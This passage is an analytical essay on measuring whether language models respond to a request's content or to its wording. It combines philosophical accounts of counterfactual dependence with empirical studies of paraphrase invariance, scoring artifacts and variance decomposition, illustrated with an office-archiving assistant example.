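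Some departures from the actual case matter more than others. If a driver hits a patch of ice at 60 miles per hour, doing 55 would be a smaller departure than doing 30. Woodward also suggests that people see removing something from a situation as a smaller departure than adding something. Without Billy's promise the scratch would have broken nothing, and we count this against the link between the scratch and the breaking. A steel barrier would have stopped Suzy's rock, but we don't count that against the link between the throw and the breaking. Which departures matter also depends on the field. Economists care whether a generalisation would survive a change in relative prices, but not whether it would survive brain surgery on consumers.

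The assistant that reacts to "kept" resembles the scratched nose. Its success depends on an office habit, and if one manager drops the habit, the link between the wish and the archiving breaks. Adding a line to the prompt that tells the assistant to ignore all requests is more like the steel barrier. Woodward also distinguishes stability from having no exceptions, since a generalisation can hold in all actual circumstances and still fail after a tiny change.

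However, stability mostly concerns invariance. Woodward gives more weight to whether the cause would still produce the effect in other circumstances than to what would happen without the cause. Even the assistant that always archives does well by that measure, so the condition has to require dependence as well as stability.

People may disagree about which departures are large. Woodward replies that they can still agree on what would happen under each one, so it helps to state the set of changes along with the verdict. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, builds a whole account of control on this idea. His example of missing control is Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. To find out how much control Frankie has, we keep his intention fixed, vary the speed and height of the ball, his tiredness and the arc of his swing, and count how often he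 would succeed. For a set of circumstances $C$, the degree of control is the success rate

$$R_C = \frac{\text{number of circumstances in } C \text{ where the agent succeeds}}{\text{number of circumstances in } C}$$

provided that the agent's plan plays a causal role in all of them. The rate also depends on what counts as success. A darts player called Bill hits the bullseye in 11 cases out of 100, lands within one inch of it in 46 and within five inches in 82.

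The set has to be well selected. Shepherd asks for enough cases that adding more would barely change the result, and for a statement of which features stay fixed and which vary. The first demand is easy to put into numbers. If an assistant's true success rate is $p$ and a tester tries $n$ independent cases, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true rate of 80 per cent, that is about 13 percentage points with ten cases and 4 with a hundred.

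Shepherd treats control as a profile of results across several sets, because an average would often hide why the results differ. He doesn't think that one set is correct, or that combining all the well-selected sets would reveal an agent's real level of control. The same person might score 0.8 in one set, 0.7 in another and 0.26 in a third, perhaps because of fatigue or anxiety. The table shows what an average could hide in a test of 100 prompts. One assistant reacts to "kept", and the other follows the request but makes a random mistake one time in five.

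| Prompts | Number | Reacts to "kept" | Follows the request, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to keep the reports, using "kept" | 80 | 100% correct | 80% correct |
| The same wish in other words | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| Requests to delete that contain "kept" | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| All prompts | 100 | 80% | 80% |

The profiles are very different even though the totals are equal. The total for the assistant that reacts to "kept" also depends on the mix of prompts, and it would drop to a third if the three groups were the same size.

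Shepherd's answer is the most useful of the four to an experimenter, because it turns a dispute about the correct range into a choice that others can inspect. The experimenter still has to make that choice. Shepherd's sets have to be fruitful for some purpose, and an experimenter who left out the second and third rows would have a large, clearly described set that didn't serve its purpose.

### When two prompts share a content

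The second row of the table depends on the assumption that different words can express the same wish, so we need a test for when two prompts have the same content. One test adapts Lewis's account of vision, in which the content of an experience is roughly the set of possible situations where the experience would be accurate. By the same standard, two sentences have the same content if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. "The company wants its old reports kept" and "The firm would like to hold on to its old reports" are close enough to count as having the same content.

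Names complicate this answer. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet, Venus, yet a person who doesn't know this can rationally believe something about one and doubt it about the other. On Frege's view, two sentences that differ only in which of these names they use then express different thoughts. Similarly, suppose the assistant has no way of knowing that "the Hartley file" and "Ledger 7" are the same document. If it keeps the document when the manager uses one name but not when the manager uses the other, it has not been misled by surface form, since a human clerk would do the same. Swapping the names becomes a fair test once the prompt explains that they refer to one document.

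Frege's test can be too strict as well. Someone who speaks good English might wonder whether every firm is a company, and so accept one of the two sentences about old reports while doubting the other. If a doubt like that showed that the sentences differ in content, almost no rewording would preserve content, and invariance would require almost nothing. A workable standard for testing is that two prompts have the same content if a competent reader, with the information available to the model, would take them as requests for the same thing.

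Wordings that meet that standard can still differ in tone and implication. "Please delete the old reports" and "Get rid of that old junk" may ask for the same deletion, although the second expresses contempt. Tone shouldn't affect which files the assistant deletes, but it might properly affect how it words its reply. Implication can affect the action too. "Some of the reports must be kept" is strictly true even if all of them must be kept, but a manager who writes it usually implies that others can be deleted. Replacing "some" with "at least some" keeps the literal meaning but removes most of that implication, so the assistant could reasonably be more cautious about deleting the rest.

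Two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, which the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call information leakage. "Half full" and "half empty" describe the same amount of water, but people are more likely to say "half empty" if the glass used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some evidence that it was. When people react differently to equivalent descriptions, some of those reactions may therefore be sensible inferences, though psychologists have often counted them as errors.

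The strength of the evidence follows from Bayes' rule. Let $D$ mean that somebody in the office has proposed deleting the reports, and let $w$ be the manager's wording. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid w)}{P(\neg D\mid w)}=\frac{P(w\mid D)}{P(w\mid \neg D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)}$$

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody has proposed deleting the reports, and that managers say either "keep the reports" or "do not delete the reports". They say "do not delete" 60 per cent of the time after such a proposal and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. The wording "do not delete" then raises the probability of a proposal to about 43 per cent, and "keep" lowers it to about 11 per cent. An assistant that checks for pending deletions only after "do not delete" might be reasoning well.

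This argument covers only differences in response that point in the direction of the evidence and are in proportion to it. It can't explain why an assistant should delete reports because the manager wrote "firm". A tester can also state in the prompt whether anyone has proposed deletion, or that a coin toss decided the wording. The choice of words then no longer provides evidence about whether deletion was proposed, and any difference that remains needs another explanation.

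### Standby cases

A more radical objection is that dependence can be missing even when the actual process is normal. Lewis described such a case himself. A man's eyes work normally and the scene in front of him causes a matching experience, but a censor stands ready to give him that same experience if the scene is any different. Because the actual scene already matches the experience, the censor does nothing. Lewis admitted that the case was hard, but he concluded that the man does not see. He thought it decisive that the man couldn't tell this scene from any other by sight.

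Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, calls this verdict wrong and reports that most of the people he consulted agreed with him. Bruce Le Catt was a pseudonym of Lewis's, so Lewis was disputing his own view. His repair breaks the process into steps. The actual scene causes an intermediate state, such as a signal in the optic nerve, and that state causes the experience. If the scene had been different, the signal would have been different too, but the censor would have noticed and stepped in. If the scene stayed the same and only the signal changed, after the censor had checked, the censor would stay idle and the experience would change to match. The signal therefore depends on the scene and the experience depends on the signal, even though the experience doesn't depend on the scene. Le Catt calls this stepwise dependence and accepts it as a substitute for ordinary dependence.

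A similar problem could arise in the office if the assistant reads requests well but the company has installed a filter that changes every delete command to an archive command. When the manager asks it to keep the reports, the assistant writes an archive command, and the filter lets it through. A tester who looks only at the files will always find them in the archive and may conclude that the request makes no difference. The tester can avoid this mistake by reading the assistant's commands before they reach the filter, or by switching the filter off.

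Le Catt's repair works only if the censor is separate from the process it watches. He says that if the censor were part of the mechanism that produces the experience, neither intuition nor his revised condition would clearly settle the case. This limits what a tester can excuse in a language model. If a separate program blocks deletion, the tester can leave it out of the range. But if training has made the model itself archive no matter what the request says, there may be no separate part to leave out, and the response's lack of dependence on the request counts against the model.

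Harry Frankfurt introduced standby cases to the philosophy of responsibility in 1969. In Heering's version, from *Explanationism about Freedom and Orthonomy*, Niklaas decides to leave his partner because he loves someone else. A rival has secretly put a chip in his brain that would have made him leave if he hadn't decided to, but it never acts. Most people would hold Niklaas responsible. Coates and Swenson handle cases like this by comparing only the causal chains that lead to the action and ignoring anything that merely stands by.

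### Whether counterfactuals are only evidence

Heering (2020) draws a larger conclusion from these cases in *Actual Control*, a thesis on free will. He distinguishes two views of what it is to respond to a reason. Modalism holds that the action and the reason must go together across a set of alternative possibilities. Explanationism, which he defends, holds that the reason must explain the action in the right way, whatever would have happened otherwise. If he is right, the sensitivity condition can't define responding to content, whatever range of variations it covers. Varying the prompt would only provide evidence that the content explains the output.

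Standby cases suggest that dependence isn't necessary. Peacocke's case of the neurophysiologist suggested that it isn't sufficient either, as does an example from Heering. Roland is bad at recognising reasons, so he wears a device that tells him what his sensible friend Daniele would do in his place. Both men leave their partners, and each loves someone else. If the reasons had been different, Daniele would have acted differently and Roland would have followed. Their patterns of dependence are the same, but Daniele leaves because he loves someone else, while Roland leaves because Daniele would.

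A modalist can answer that Roland's device is an outside influence and that we should ask how he would act without it. Heering replies that Daniele might secretly rely on a wise friend who explains things to him. We would still count Daniele as responding to reasons, yet without the friend he might do no better than Roland. A tester could instead alter the device's message and leave Roland's situation unchanged. Roland would obey the false message, which would show that he was following the message. But Heering also quotes Christopher Peacocke, who conjectured in 1979, writing about perception, that somebody can invent a counterexample to any suitable counterfactual condition, however complex. The condition has been repaired many times, which gives that conjecture some support.

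Heering uses coincidences to work out what the right kind of explanation is. When a pancake happens to look like Elvis Presley, one explanation covers the shape of the pancake and another covers the shape of Elvis's head, but nothing explains why they match. On his account, an action responds to a reason only if a single explanation covers both why the agent did it and why it was the rational thing to do. The assistant that reacts to "kept" comes closer to meeting this requirement than one might expect, because the company's wish explains both why archiving is right and why the manager typed the word that set it off. Heering allows that a shared source can be enough to rule out some coincidences, but he requires a tighter connection for rational action. It is as hard to specify how tight that connection must be as it is to specify the width of a range.

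*Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* defends the modal view against Carolina Sartorio's objection that facts about what an agent would have done play no part in what actually happened and so can't make the action free. The paper restates the objection as a worry that such facts explain nothing about the action, and answers it with Lewis's model of causal explanation, in which explaining an event means giving information about its causal history.

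The dispute matters less to experimenters than to metaphysicians, because both sides can accept that varying the prompt is a good way to find out what an assistant responds to. They disagree about what to say when the results don't match the actual process, as with the censor and Roland. In those cases it is better to follow explanationism and look at how the action came about before trusting the pattern.

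### What a fair range includes

A fair test of whether an assistant responds to the content of a request should vary at least the following:

- The wording, across expressions that a competent reader with the same information would take as the same request. Without these, a trigger word can pass.
- The content, across several requests that call for different responses, with the wording as close to the original as possible. Otherwise the assistant that always archives can pass.
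- The usual pairing of words and wishes, through prompts that separate them. These matter even if they are rare in practice.
- Ordinary background details, such as the date, the layout and the other documents in the prompt. A link that breaks when one of these changes is too fragile to support a general claim about the assistant.

The range may leave out languages the assistant never learned, text too garbled for anyone to read, and names it could not have connected, since failures there show a lack of ability or information. It may also leave out rewordings that carry different implications or leak information, unless the prompt supplies what the wording would otherwise suggest. The range should include a separate filter only if the question is about the whole office system rather than the assistant.

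Other choices depend on why someone is asking. A company deciding whether to trust the assistant with its archive should weight prompts by how often its staff would write them and how much damage a mistake would do. A researcher who wants to know what the assistant responds to should give the rare prompts whose literal wording differs from what the user wants far more weight than their frequency would justify. For someone assigning blame, how well the assistant understood the request may matter more than how reliably it acted on it.

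## How content effects and wording effects are measured

After choosing a range of prompts, a tester needs a way to turn the outputs into numbers. Researchers have proposed several methods, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same outputs.

### Invariance and equivariance

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take two definitions from the mathematics of symmetry. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a prompt, and $g$ an operation that turns one prompt into another. If $g$ is a rewording, invariance requires that for every $x$

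$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

If $g$ changes the content, equivariance requires

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

where $g'$ is the fitting change in the output. For example, $g$ might turn requests to keep the reports into requests to delete them, and the reverse. Then $g'$ swaps archiving and deletion. Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ leaves the output alone. Equivariance is stricter than dependence, which requires only that probability shift in the right direction.

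The assistant that always archives satisfies the first equation and fails the second. But an assistant that does the opposite of every request satisfies both, because rewording a request doesn't change its response and swapping the request swaps the response. The equations only relate outputs to one another, so a tester also has to check at least one response against what the manager wanted.

Pres and colleagues, who want to train models for consistency, fold both equations into one score for a pair of prompts and the responses to them:

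$$\phi = \mathbb{1}[R(x_1,x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)] - 1$$

$R$ states how the prompts are related, and $S$ states how the responses should be related. The score is 0 if the responses satisfy $S$ and −1 if they don't. In a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, $R$ covers prompts that ask the same question but reveal different opinions, and $S$ requires equivalent answers. The paper also describes a mixed case, in which responses should agree within a class of prompts and differ in a prescribed way between classes. The office needs this pattern, with one class for each task a manager might want done.

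Comparing single responses penalises randomness as if it were a reaction to wording. Suppose an assistant archives with probability 0.9 under either of two wordings, which makes it perfectly invariant. If a tester draws one response to each wording, the two agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so the average score is −0.18, compared with a perfect 0 for an assistant that always archives.

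Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a related property. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, for all values $z$ and $z'$,

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

apart from cases with probability zero. $Z$ is something that should make no difference, and $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A program that judges whether a restaurant review is favourable should treat "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" alike.

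Their definition concerns where a text comes from, which a simple rewording leaves out. Let $Z$ be the manager who types the request. A chatty manager who wanted the same thing as a curt one would have written a longer, more detailed message, and changing a word or two of the curt message doesn't reproduce that.

Only one manager wrote each message, so the office's records never contain both versions. Veitch and colleagues conclude that nobody can check counterfactual invariance from such records alone, but they derive weaker conditions that people can test using the records. In some settings, an invariant predictor's outputs must be statistically independent of $Z$. In others, they must be independent of $Z$ among cases with the same correct answer. Which condition applies depends on what causes what in the data, and meeting it doesn't prove invariance. An experimenter can test invariance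 more directly by running both versions of a message, but has to guess what the other manager would have written.

### Separating the numbers from the story

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measures both kinds of effect in school arithmetic word problems. The correct answer depends on the numbers and the operation, such as addition, but not on whether the story is about trees or T-shirts.

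They distinguished a total effect from a direct effect. To measure the total effect of the numbers, they replaced the numbers freely, which usually changes the correct answer. For example, 87 candies shared among 29 friends became 35 candies shared among 5. To measure the direct effect, they allowed only replacements that keep the correct answer the same. A school with 13 buildings of 10 classrooms became one with 65 buildings of 2, and both have 130 classrooms. In symbols,

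$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_{n'}[\delta(P,P')], \qquad \text{DCE} = \mathbb{E}_{n' \text{ with the same answer}}[\delta(P,P')]$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are the model's probabilities for each possible answer before and after new numbers $n'$ replace the old ones. In the simplest version, $\delta$ is 1 if the model's top answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A model that does the arithmetic should have a total effect near 1 and a direct effect near 0.

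They treated the text in the same way. To measure its direct effect, they replaced one story with another that used the same numbers and operation. For example, a problem about 6 cases of 17 T-shirts became one about 17 friends riding a roller coaster that costs 6 tickets each. This changes the subject as well as the surface form, but the calculation stays the same.

The study covered thirteen older models, from small versions of GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci-003. Most of the models not trained to follow instructions changed their top answer almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. Davinci-003 did much better on problems with two numbers, where the direct effect of the numbers was 0.17, meaning that it changed its answer 17 per cent of the time when it should have kept it. On problems with three numbers, the direct effect rose to 0.87.

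Stolfo and colleagues also tracked the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, and two models did better by this measure. Their top answers barely distinguished the two kinds of change, but their probabilities shifted in the right direction. Measured by probability, the total effect of the numbers was 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX.

Stolfo and colleagues could not vary the operation on its own, because turning an addition problem into a subtraction problem also changes the words around it. Instead, they compared the total effect of the text with the direct effect of the story and treated the difference as a rough indication of the operation's effect.

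### An invented example with ten prompts

A tester can cross several contents with several wordings instead of relying on a single edit. In this invented example, the tester uses five wordings to tell the office assistant to keep the reports and five matching wordings to tell it to erase them. The fifth wording uses negation, with "do not erase the reports" for keeping them and "do not keep the reports" for erasing them. The table gives the assistant's true archiving rates.

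| Wording | Told to keep | Told to erase | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 (negation) | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it splits exactly into a part between contents and a part between wordings of the same content. The two content means, 0.80 and 0.20, each lie 0.30 from the overall mean, so the variance between contents is $0.30^2 = 0.09$. Among the "keep" wordings, the squared distances from 0.80 are 0.0225, 0.01, 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.041. The "erase" wordings also average 0.041. The content share is therefore

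$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.041} \approx 69\%$$

Without the fifth wording, the content means are 0.90 and 0.10. The variance between contents is 0.16 and the variance between wordings is 0.00125, so the content share rises to 99 per cent. A single wording accounts for almost the whole gap, so the share depends as much on the tester's choice of prompts as on the assistant.

The assistant follows four wordings well but gets the negation backwards, archiving more often when told not to keep the reports than when told not to erase them. The "Difference" column shows this pattern, but a share of 69 per cent could also describe an assistant that is somewhat unreliable under every wording. The share also doesn't record direction, so an assistant that did the reverse of everything in the table would have the same share.

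A tester who ignores content would miss the fault completely. Averaged over both requests, the fifth wording leads to archiving half the time, just like the third and fourth. If the tester compared only the average archiving rate for each wording, they would find rates between 0.475 and 0.525, with a variance of 0.00025. The rest of the variance between wordings, about 0.041, is an interaction, which means that the effect of the wording depends on the content. This example also shows why the conditions of Veitch and colleagues can't prove invariance, since archiving is almost independent of the wording overall even though the wording causes errors on individual requests.

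Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, ran a real experiment of this shape. They gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models playing five different characters, and crossed the characters with five equivalent versions each of the character's description, the instructions, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answers. That makes 3,125 prompts for each item. Their "artifact share" compares what the four irrelevant components explain with what the character explains:

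$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\sum_{k} R_k^2}{\sum_{k} R_k^2 + R_{\text{character}}^2}$$

Each $R^2$ is the share of total variation that one component explains by itself. For many items, the artifact component (wording and format) explained more than 50 per cent of the variation in answers, which is more than the character explained.

Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out interactions. For the office assistant, it compares 0.00025 with 0.09 and gives an artifact share of 0.3 per cent, although variation between wordings makes up 31 per cent of the total. They also warn against interpreting a tiny effect as robustness. The smallest models hardly reacted to some components because they failed to process them.

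*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split. It added typos, padding and paraphrases to standard test questions, recorded whether each answer was correct, and divided the variance into a part between questions and a part between versions of the same question. Variance between versions made up roughly half of the total for most open models, and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Variance between questions measures how much they differ in difficulty, which isn't the same as an effect of content. The assistant that always archives is right about every request to keep and wrong about every request to delete, however the manager words them. All its variance lies between questions, so it would count as perfectly robust by this measure.

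### Noise and a baseline for comparison

A tester has to estimate the true rates in the table from a limited number of runs, and sampling error adds variance. With $n$ runs per prompt, this added variance (the square of the standard error) averages $0.119/n$ over the ten prompts. With twenty runs per prompt it is about 0.006, most of which is counted as wording variance, and the expected content share falls from 69 to about 66 per cent. With one run per prompt it is 0.119, nearly as much as all the real variance, and the share falls to about 43 per cent.

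Running each prompt several times lets a tester estimate the noise and subtract it. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe their estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 per cent of the variance in outputs on creative tasks to differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt.

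Wording has an effect beyond this noise. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares five attempts at a question in the same wording with five attempts that each use a different wording. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both differences were statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test.

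More runs reduce only the noise between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions, wordings and repeated runs as separate sources of random variation. The tester reduces the variation from each source by averaging over more questions, more wordings or more runs, respectively. With a thousand runs of the five wordings, the tester could measure the assistant's response to those five very precisely but would learn little about how it would respond to a sixth.

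Changing a text's content always changes some of its words too, so even without noise, the effect has to be compared with that of changing the wording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1 per cent of answers, so the first figure is little evidence of a gender effect.

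Yang and colleagues compare each content change with a paraphrase that alters about the same proportion of tokens. The proportions need to match because edits that change more tokens have larger effects. In one medical task, paraphrases that changed 5 per cent of the tokens flipped 6 per cent of the answers, and those that changed 60 per cent flipped 14 per cent. Allowing for sampling noise is not enough to separate content effects from wording effects. In another set of tests, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the noise between runs, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

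The method can still detect effects. Swapping the patient's gender changed 87 per cent of one model's answers to the question "Is this patient male?" and 96 per cent of another's. But some paraphrases may alter the meaning slightly, which inflates the baseline and can hide a small content effect. A result that doesn't exceed the baseline is therefore weak evidence that the content has no effect.

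Counting changed answers also misses shifts in probability that leave the most likely answer the same. If the assistant's probability of archiving falls from 0.95 to 0.85, for example, archiving is still its most likely response. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the full probabilities and recording the direction of any shift, though these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. In a test with short biographies, making the subject female lowered a model's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, but changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did.

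### From the prompt to the model's own state

All these measures describe how outputs respond to prompts. Bishop's condition concerned how behaviour responds to an agent's intention, a later step in the process. A tester who changes "keep" to "erase" is trying to give the assistant a different goal, but can observe only the prompt and the response.

Two hypothetical assistants could produce identical outputs for different reasons. A new request changes the first assistant's goal in 70 per cent of runs, and its response always follows its goal. The request always changes the second assistant's goal, but its response follows the new goal in only 70 per cent of runs. Each gives its old response in the other 30 per cent, the first because it didn't take in the request and the second because it didn't act on its new goal.

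Changing one detail in a prompt can also change what the model assumes about other details. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked a model to play a shopper and varied only the price of a product. When they raised the price, the model also assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that a competing product cost more. These assumptions affect whether the new price seems high. People's willingness to buy fell steadily as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers' willingness first rose and then fell. A request to erase the reports could similarly lead a model to assume things the tester didn't intend.

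*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) points out that human subjects also fill in missing details, so the problem isn't unique to models. But random assignment can't change what people paid last month, while a simulated shopper has only the past that the prompt implies.

Gui and Toubia argue that spelling out the missing details, an obvious remedy, draws the model's attention to things a real shopper might ignore. They got better results by describing the experiment in the prompt, so that the model had no reason to treat the price as a clue. This method has a drawback for tests of goals, because a model that has been told about an experiment may not behave as it would in ordinary use.

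*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) criticises a study that simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and American participants in English, so any difference between the groups could have come from culture or from language. Simulating both groups in both languages would separate the two effects.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure the intermediate states themselves. Their model moved through a small maze, where a bad move can come from a wrong belief about the maze, from a preference for the wrong place, or from a failure to use either. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, and defined the gap between belief and action as

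$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[v(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[v(s,a)]$$

Here $q$ is the estimated belief about the current state $s$, $v(s,a)$ is the inferred value of the place move $a$ leads to, and $a$ is the move the model made. The gap is zero if no other move looks better given that belief. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it reasoned in writing. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into it anyway.

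Those three cases are hard to explain as misreadings of the maze. The averages are less certain. The inferred preferences predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions, so part of the measured gap may come from errors in the inferred preferences.

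## Experiments that reword a prompt and keep its meaning

Experimenters test invariance by giving a model the same request in different words and comparing the responses. Early experiments found large differences. Critics have since asked how much of the difference came from the models and how much from crude scoring or rewordings that changed the meaning.

### Early studies of paraphrase and format

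Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model's answer about a fact depends on how the sentence is worded. They took 38 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, expressed each in several sentences with a blank, and checked whether a model filled the blank with the same word every time. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, report that the test used 328 hand-curated paraphrases and that the models were inconsistent, much more so for some relations than for others. The test checks only whether a model's answers agree, so a model that always gives Lyon as the capital of France would pass.

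FormatSpread, a method from Melanie Sclar and colleagues, leaves the question unchanged and varies only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the characters that separate the parts of a prompt. For example, "Question:" can become "QUESTION -" without changing the meaning. According to Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, though the typical gap was smaller.

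Moran Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models, on more than 6.5 million cases in all. The wording changed the models' scores and their ranking. If one model scores 70 per cent under one instruction and 62 under another, while a second model scores 66 under both, a ranking based on either instruction alone depends partly on the wording.

Bowen Cao and colleagues reworded individual requests instead of the instructions for a whole task. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, people reviewed them, and the researchers compared each model's best and worst results. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap was 45 percentage points and the worst score was 9 per cent. Sadrieh notes that results varied slightly more across wordings for this 70-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model did better on average.

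Noise widens the gap between the best and worst wordings. Suppose a model succeeds half the time whatever the wording, and a tester runs ten wordings of each request once. At least one run will succeed for 99.9 per cent of requests, and all ten will succeed for only 0.1 per cent. A tester who picked the best and worst wording separately for each request would therefore report a gap of nearly 100 points, even though wording has no effect on the model's success rate. Noise has less effect on gaps between formats that are each tested on many questions, because most of it averages out.

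### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured brittleness comes from rigid scoring of the answers. Suppose a tester asks the office assistant what it did with the reports, and a program marks the answer correct only if it contains the word "archived". If one wording of the question gets "I archived them" and another gets "They're in the archive now", the program passes the first answer and fails the second, even though the assistant did the same thing both times.

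Comparing answers by letter can be misleading when the options of a multiple-choice question are shuffled. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which presents a collection of Taiwanese exam questions, checked another dataset for repeated questions with different answers. It found 322 apparent conflicts, but only one was real. In the others, the options were in a different order, so the same answer had a different letter. These were answer keys, not model outputs, but a tester who shuffles the options and compares a model's letters would also count the same answer as a different one. The tester could also miss real inconsistency, because a model that always picks option A would look perfectly consistent even though its answer changes after each shuffle.

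Rigid scoring can't fully explain the effect of wording, which persists when language models read and grade the answers. Cao's requests were open-ended, and a language model graded the responses instead of a program that looks for a word. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to describe creatures from other planets. Three judging models read each description and decided whether ten features, such as how the creature moves, differed from those of animals on Earth. The judges agreed closely with one another, and the scores still depended on how the prompt was worded.

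Even so, part of that dependence may come from the scoring rule. Any feature the description leaves out counts as Earth-like, so a wording that produces a longer answer can raise the score without making the creature any stranger. One of the study's prompts asks for a creature "in full detail", including anything about its biology that would help someone understand it. Grok 4.7 scored 6.8 out of 10 with that prompt, compared with 4.6 for the plain request. But asking for more biology changes the meaning of the request, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

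Judging models also sometimes label the same answer differently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, built ProtectionBench, a test in which a model chooses which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog standing in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen into it. Two judging models labelled each answer with the choice it made. They agreed on 99 per cent of the answers from six models accessed over the internet, but on only 84 per cent of those from the Qwen3.5 family. Further judges settled the disagreements, and a person who checked 100 of the final labels at random found them all correct. A study without these extra steps could have mistaken differences between the judges for changes in a model's choices.

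The reply by Hua and colleagues is therefore most convincing for tests that look for a short answer in a fixed form, especially when the format of the prompt affects the format of the answer. It is less convincing when differences remain after a careful reading of the answers. It doesn't apply to differences in what an assistant does, such as moving the reports to the archive after one wording and to the bin after another, because the tester has no answer to misread.

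### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

A computer can misjudge whether two prompts mean the same thing. A common method turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the two lists are. Alkaeed and colleagues give the example of a doctor's note that says a patient "has chest pain" and one that says the patient "denies chest pain". The two sentences say opposite things, but they can get a high similarity score because they share a subject and most of their words.

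An unchecked rewording of this kind does more than add noise to the results, because it penalises the better reader. Suppose 5 per cent of a study's rewordings reverse the meaning. A model that reads every note correctly will change its answer in those cases, and the study will count each change as a failure. A model that overlooks "denies" will give the same answer as before and look perfectly stable. The damage is greater in tests that record the worst result. With ten rewordings of each question and a 5 per cent error rate, the chance that at least one of the ten has a different meaning is

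$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

so a perfect reader could appear to fail on two questions in five.

Alkaeed and colleagues replaced similarity with entailment, which holds when one text must be true if another is. A rewording $p'$ of a prompt $p$ passes only if each entails the other:

$$p \models p' \quad\text{and}\quad p' \models p$$

The study started with 200 medical questions and ten candidate rewordings of each. A model trained to recognise entailment filtered the candidates, keeping a rewording only if it and the original entailed each other. "The patient has chest pain" fails this check as a rewording of "the patient has severe chest pain" because it doesn't entail that the pain is severe. A second language model then refined the selection, and a clinical expert audited it.

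Two descriptions can entail each other and still suggest different things, as the half-full glass showed, and a reader might reasonably respond to that difference. The rules for ProtectionBench try to address this. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash write one new version of each of their 285 prompts. Each new version had to keep the physical facts, the numbers and the order of the two options, and it could not add a hazard, a conclusion about risk or a moral rule. Two other models then judged whether each version had the same meaning, kept the constraints of the task, was natural English and really differed in wording. If either judge objected on any point, the researchers dropped the version instead of repairing it, which left 262 versions.

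The requirement that the wording really differ is easy to overlook. Without it, a study could report near-perfect invariance after changing a comma.

The researchers also read 50 of the new versions themselves and found none that changed the meaning. If they picked the 50 at random, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, or about 15 of the 262. One accepted version concerns a spaniel and a watercolour painting in the rain. The original says that whichever the model deals with second "will remain in the rain for another minute". The new version describes it as "having to stay exposed", which makes the wait sound slightly worse for the dog. Few people would call that a change of meaning, but it might slightly influence an undecided reader.

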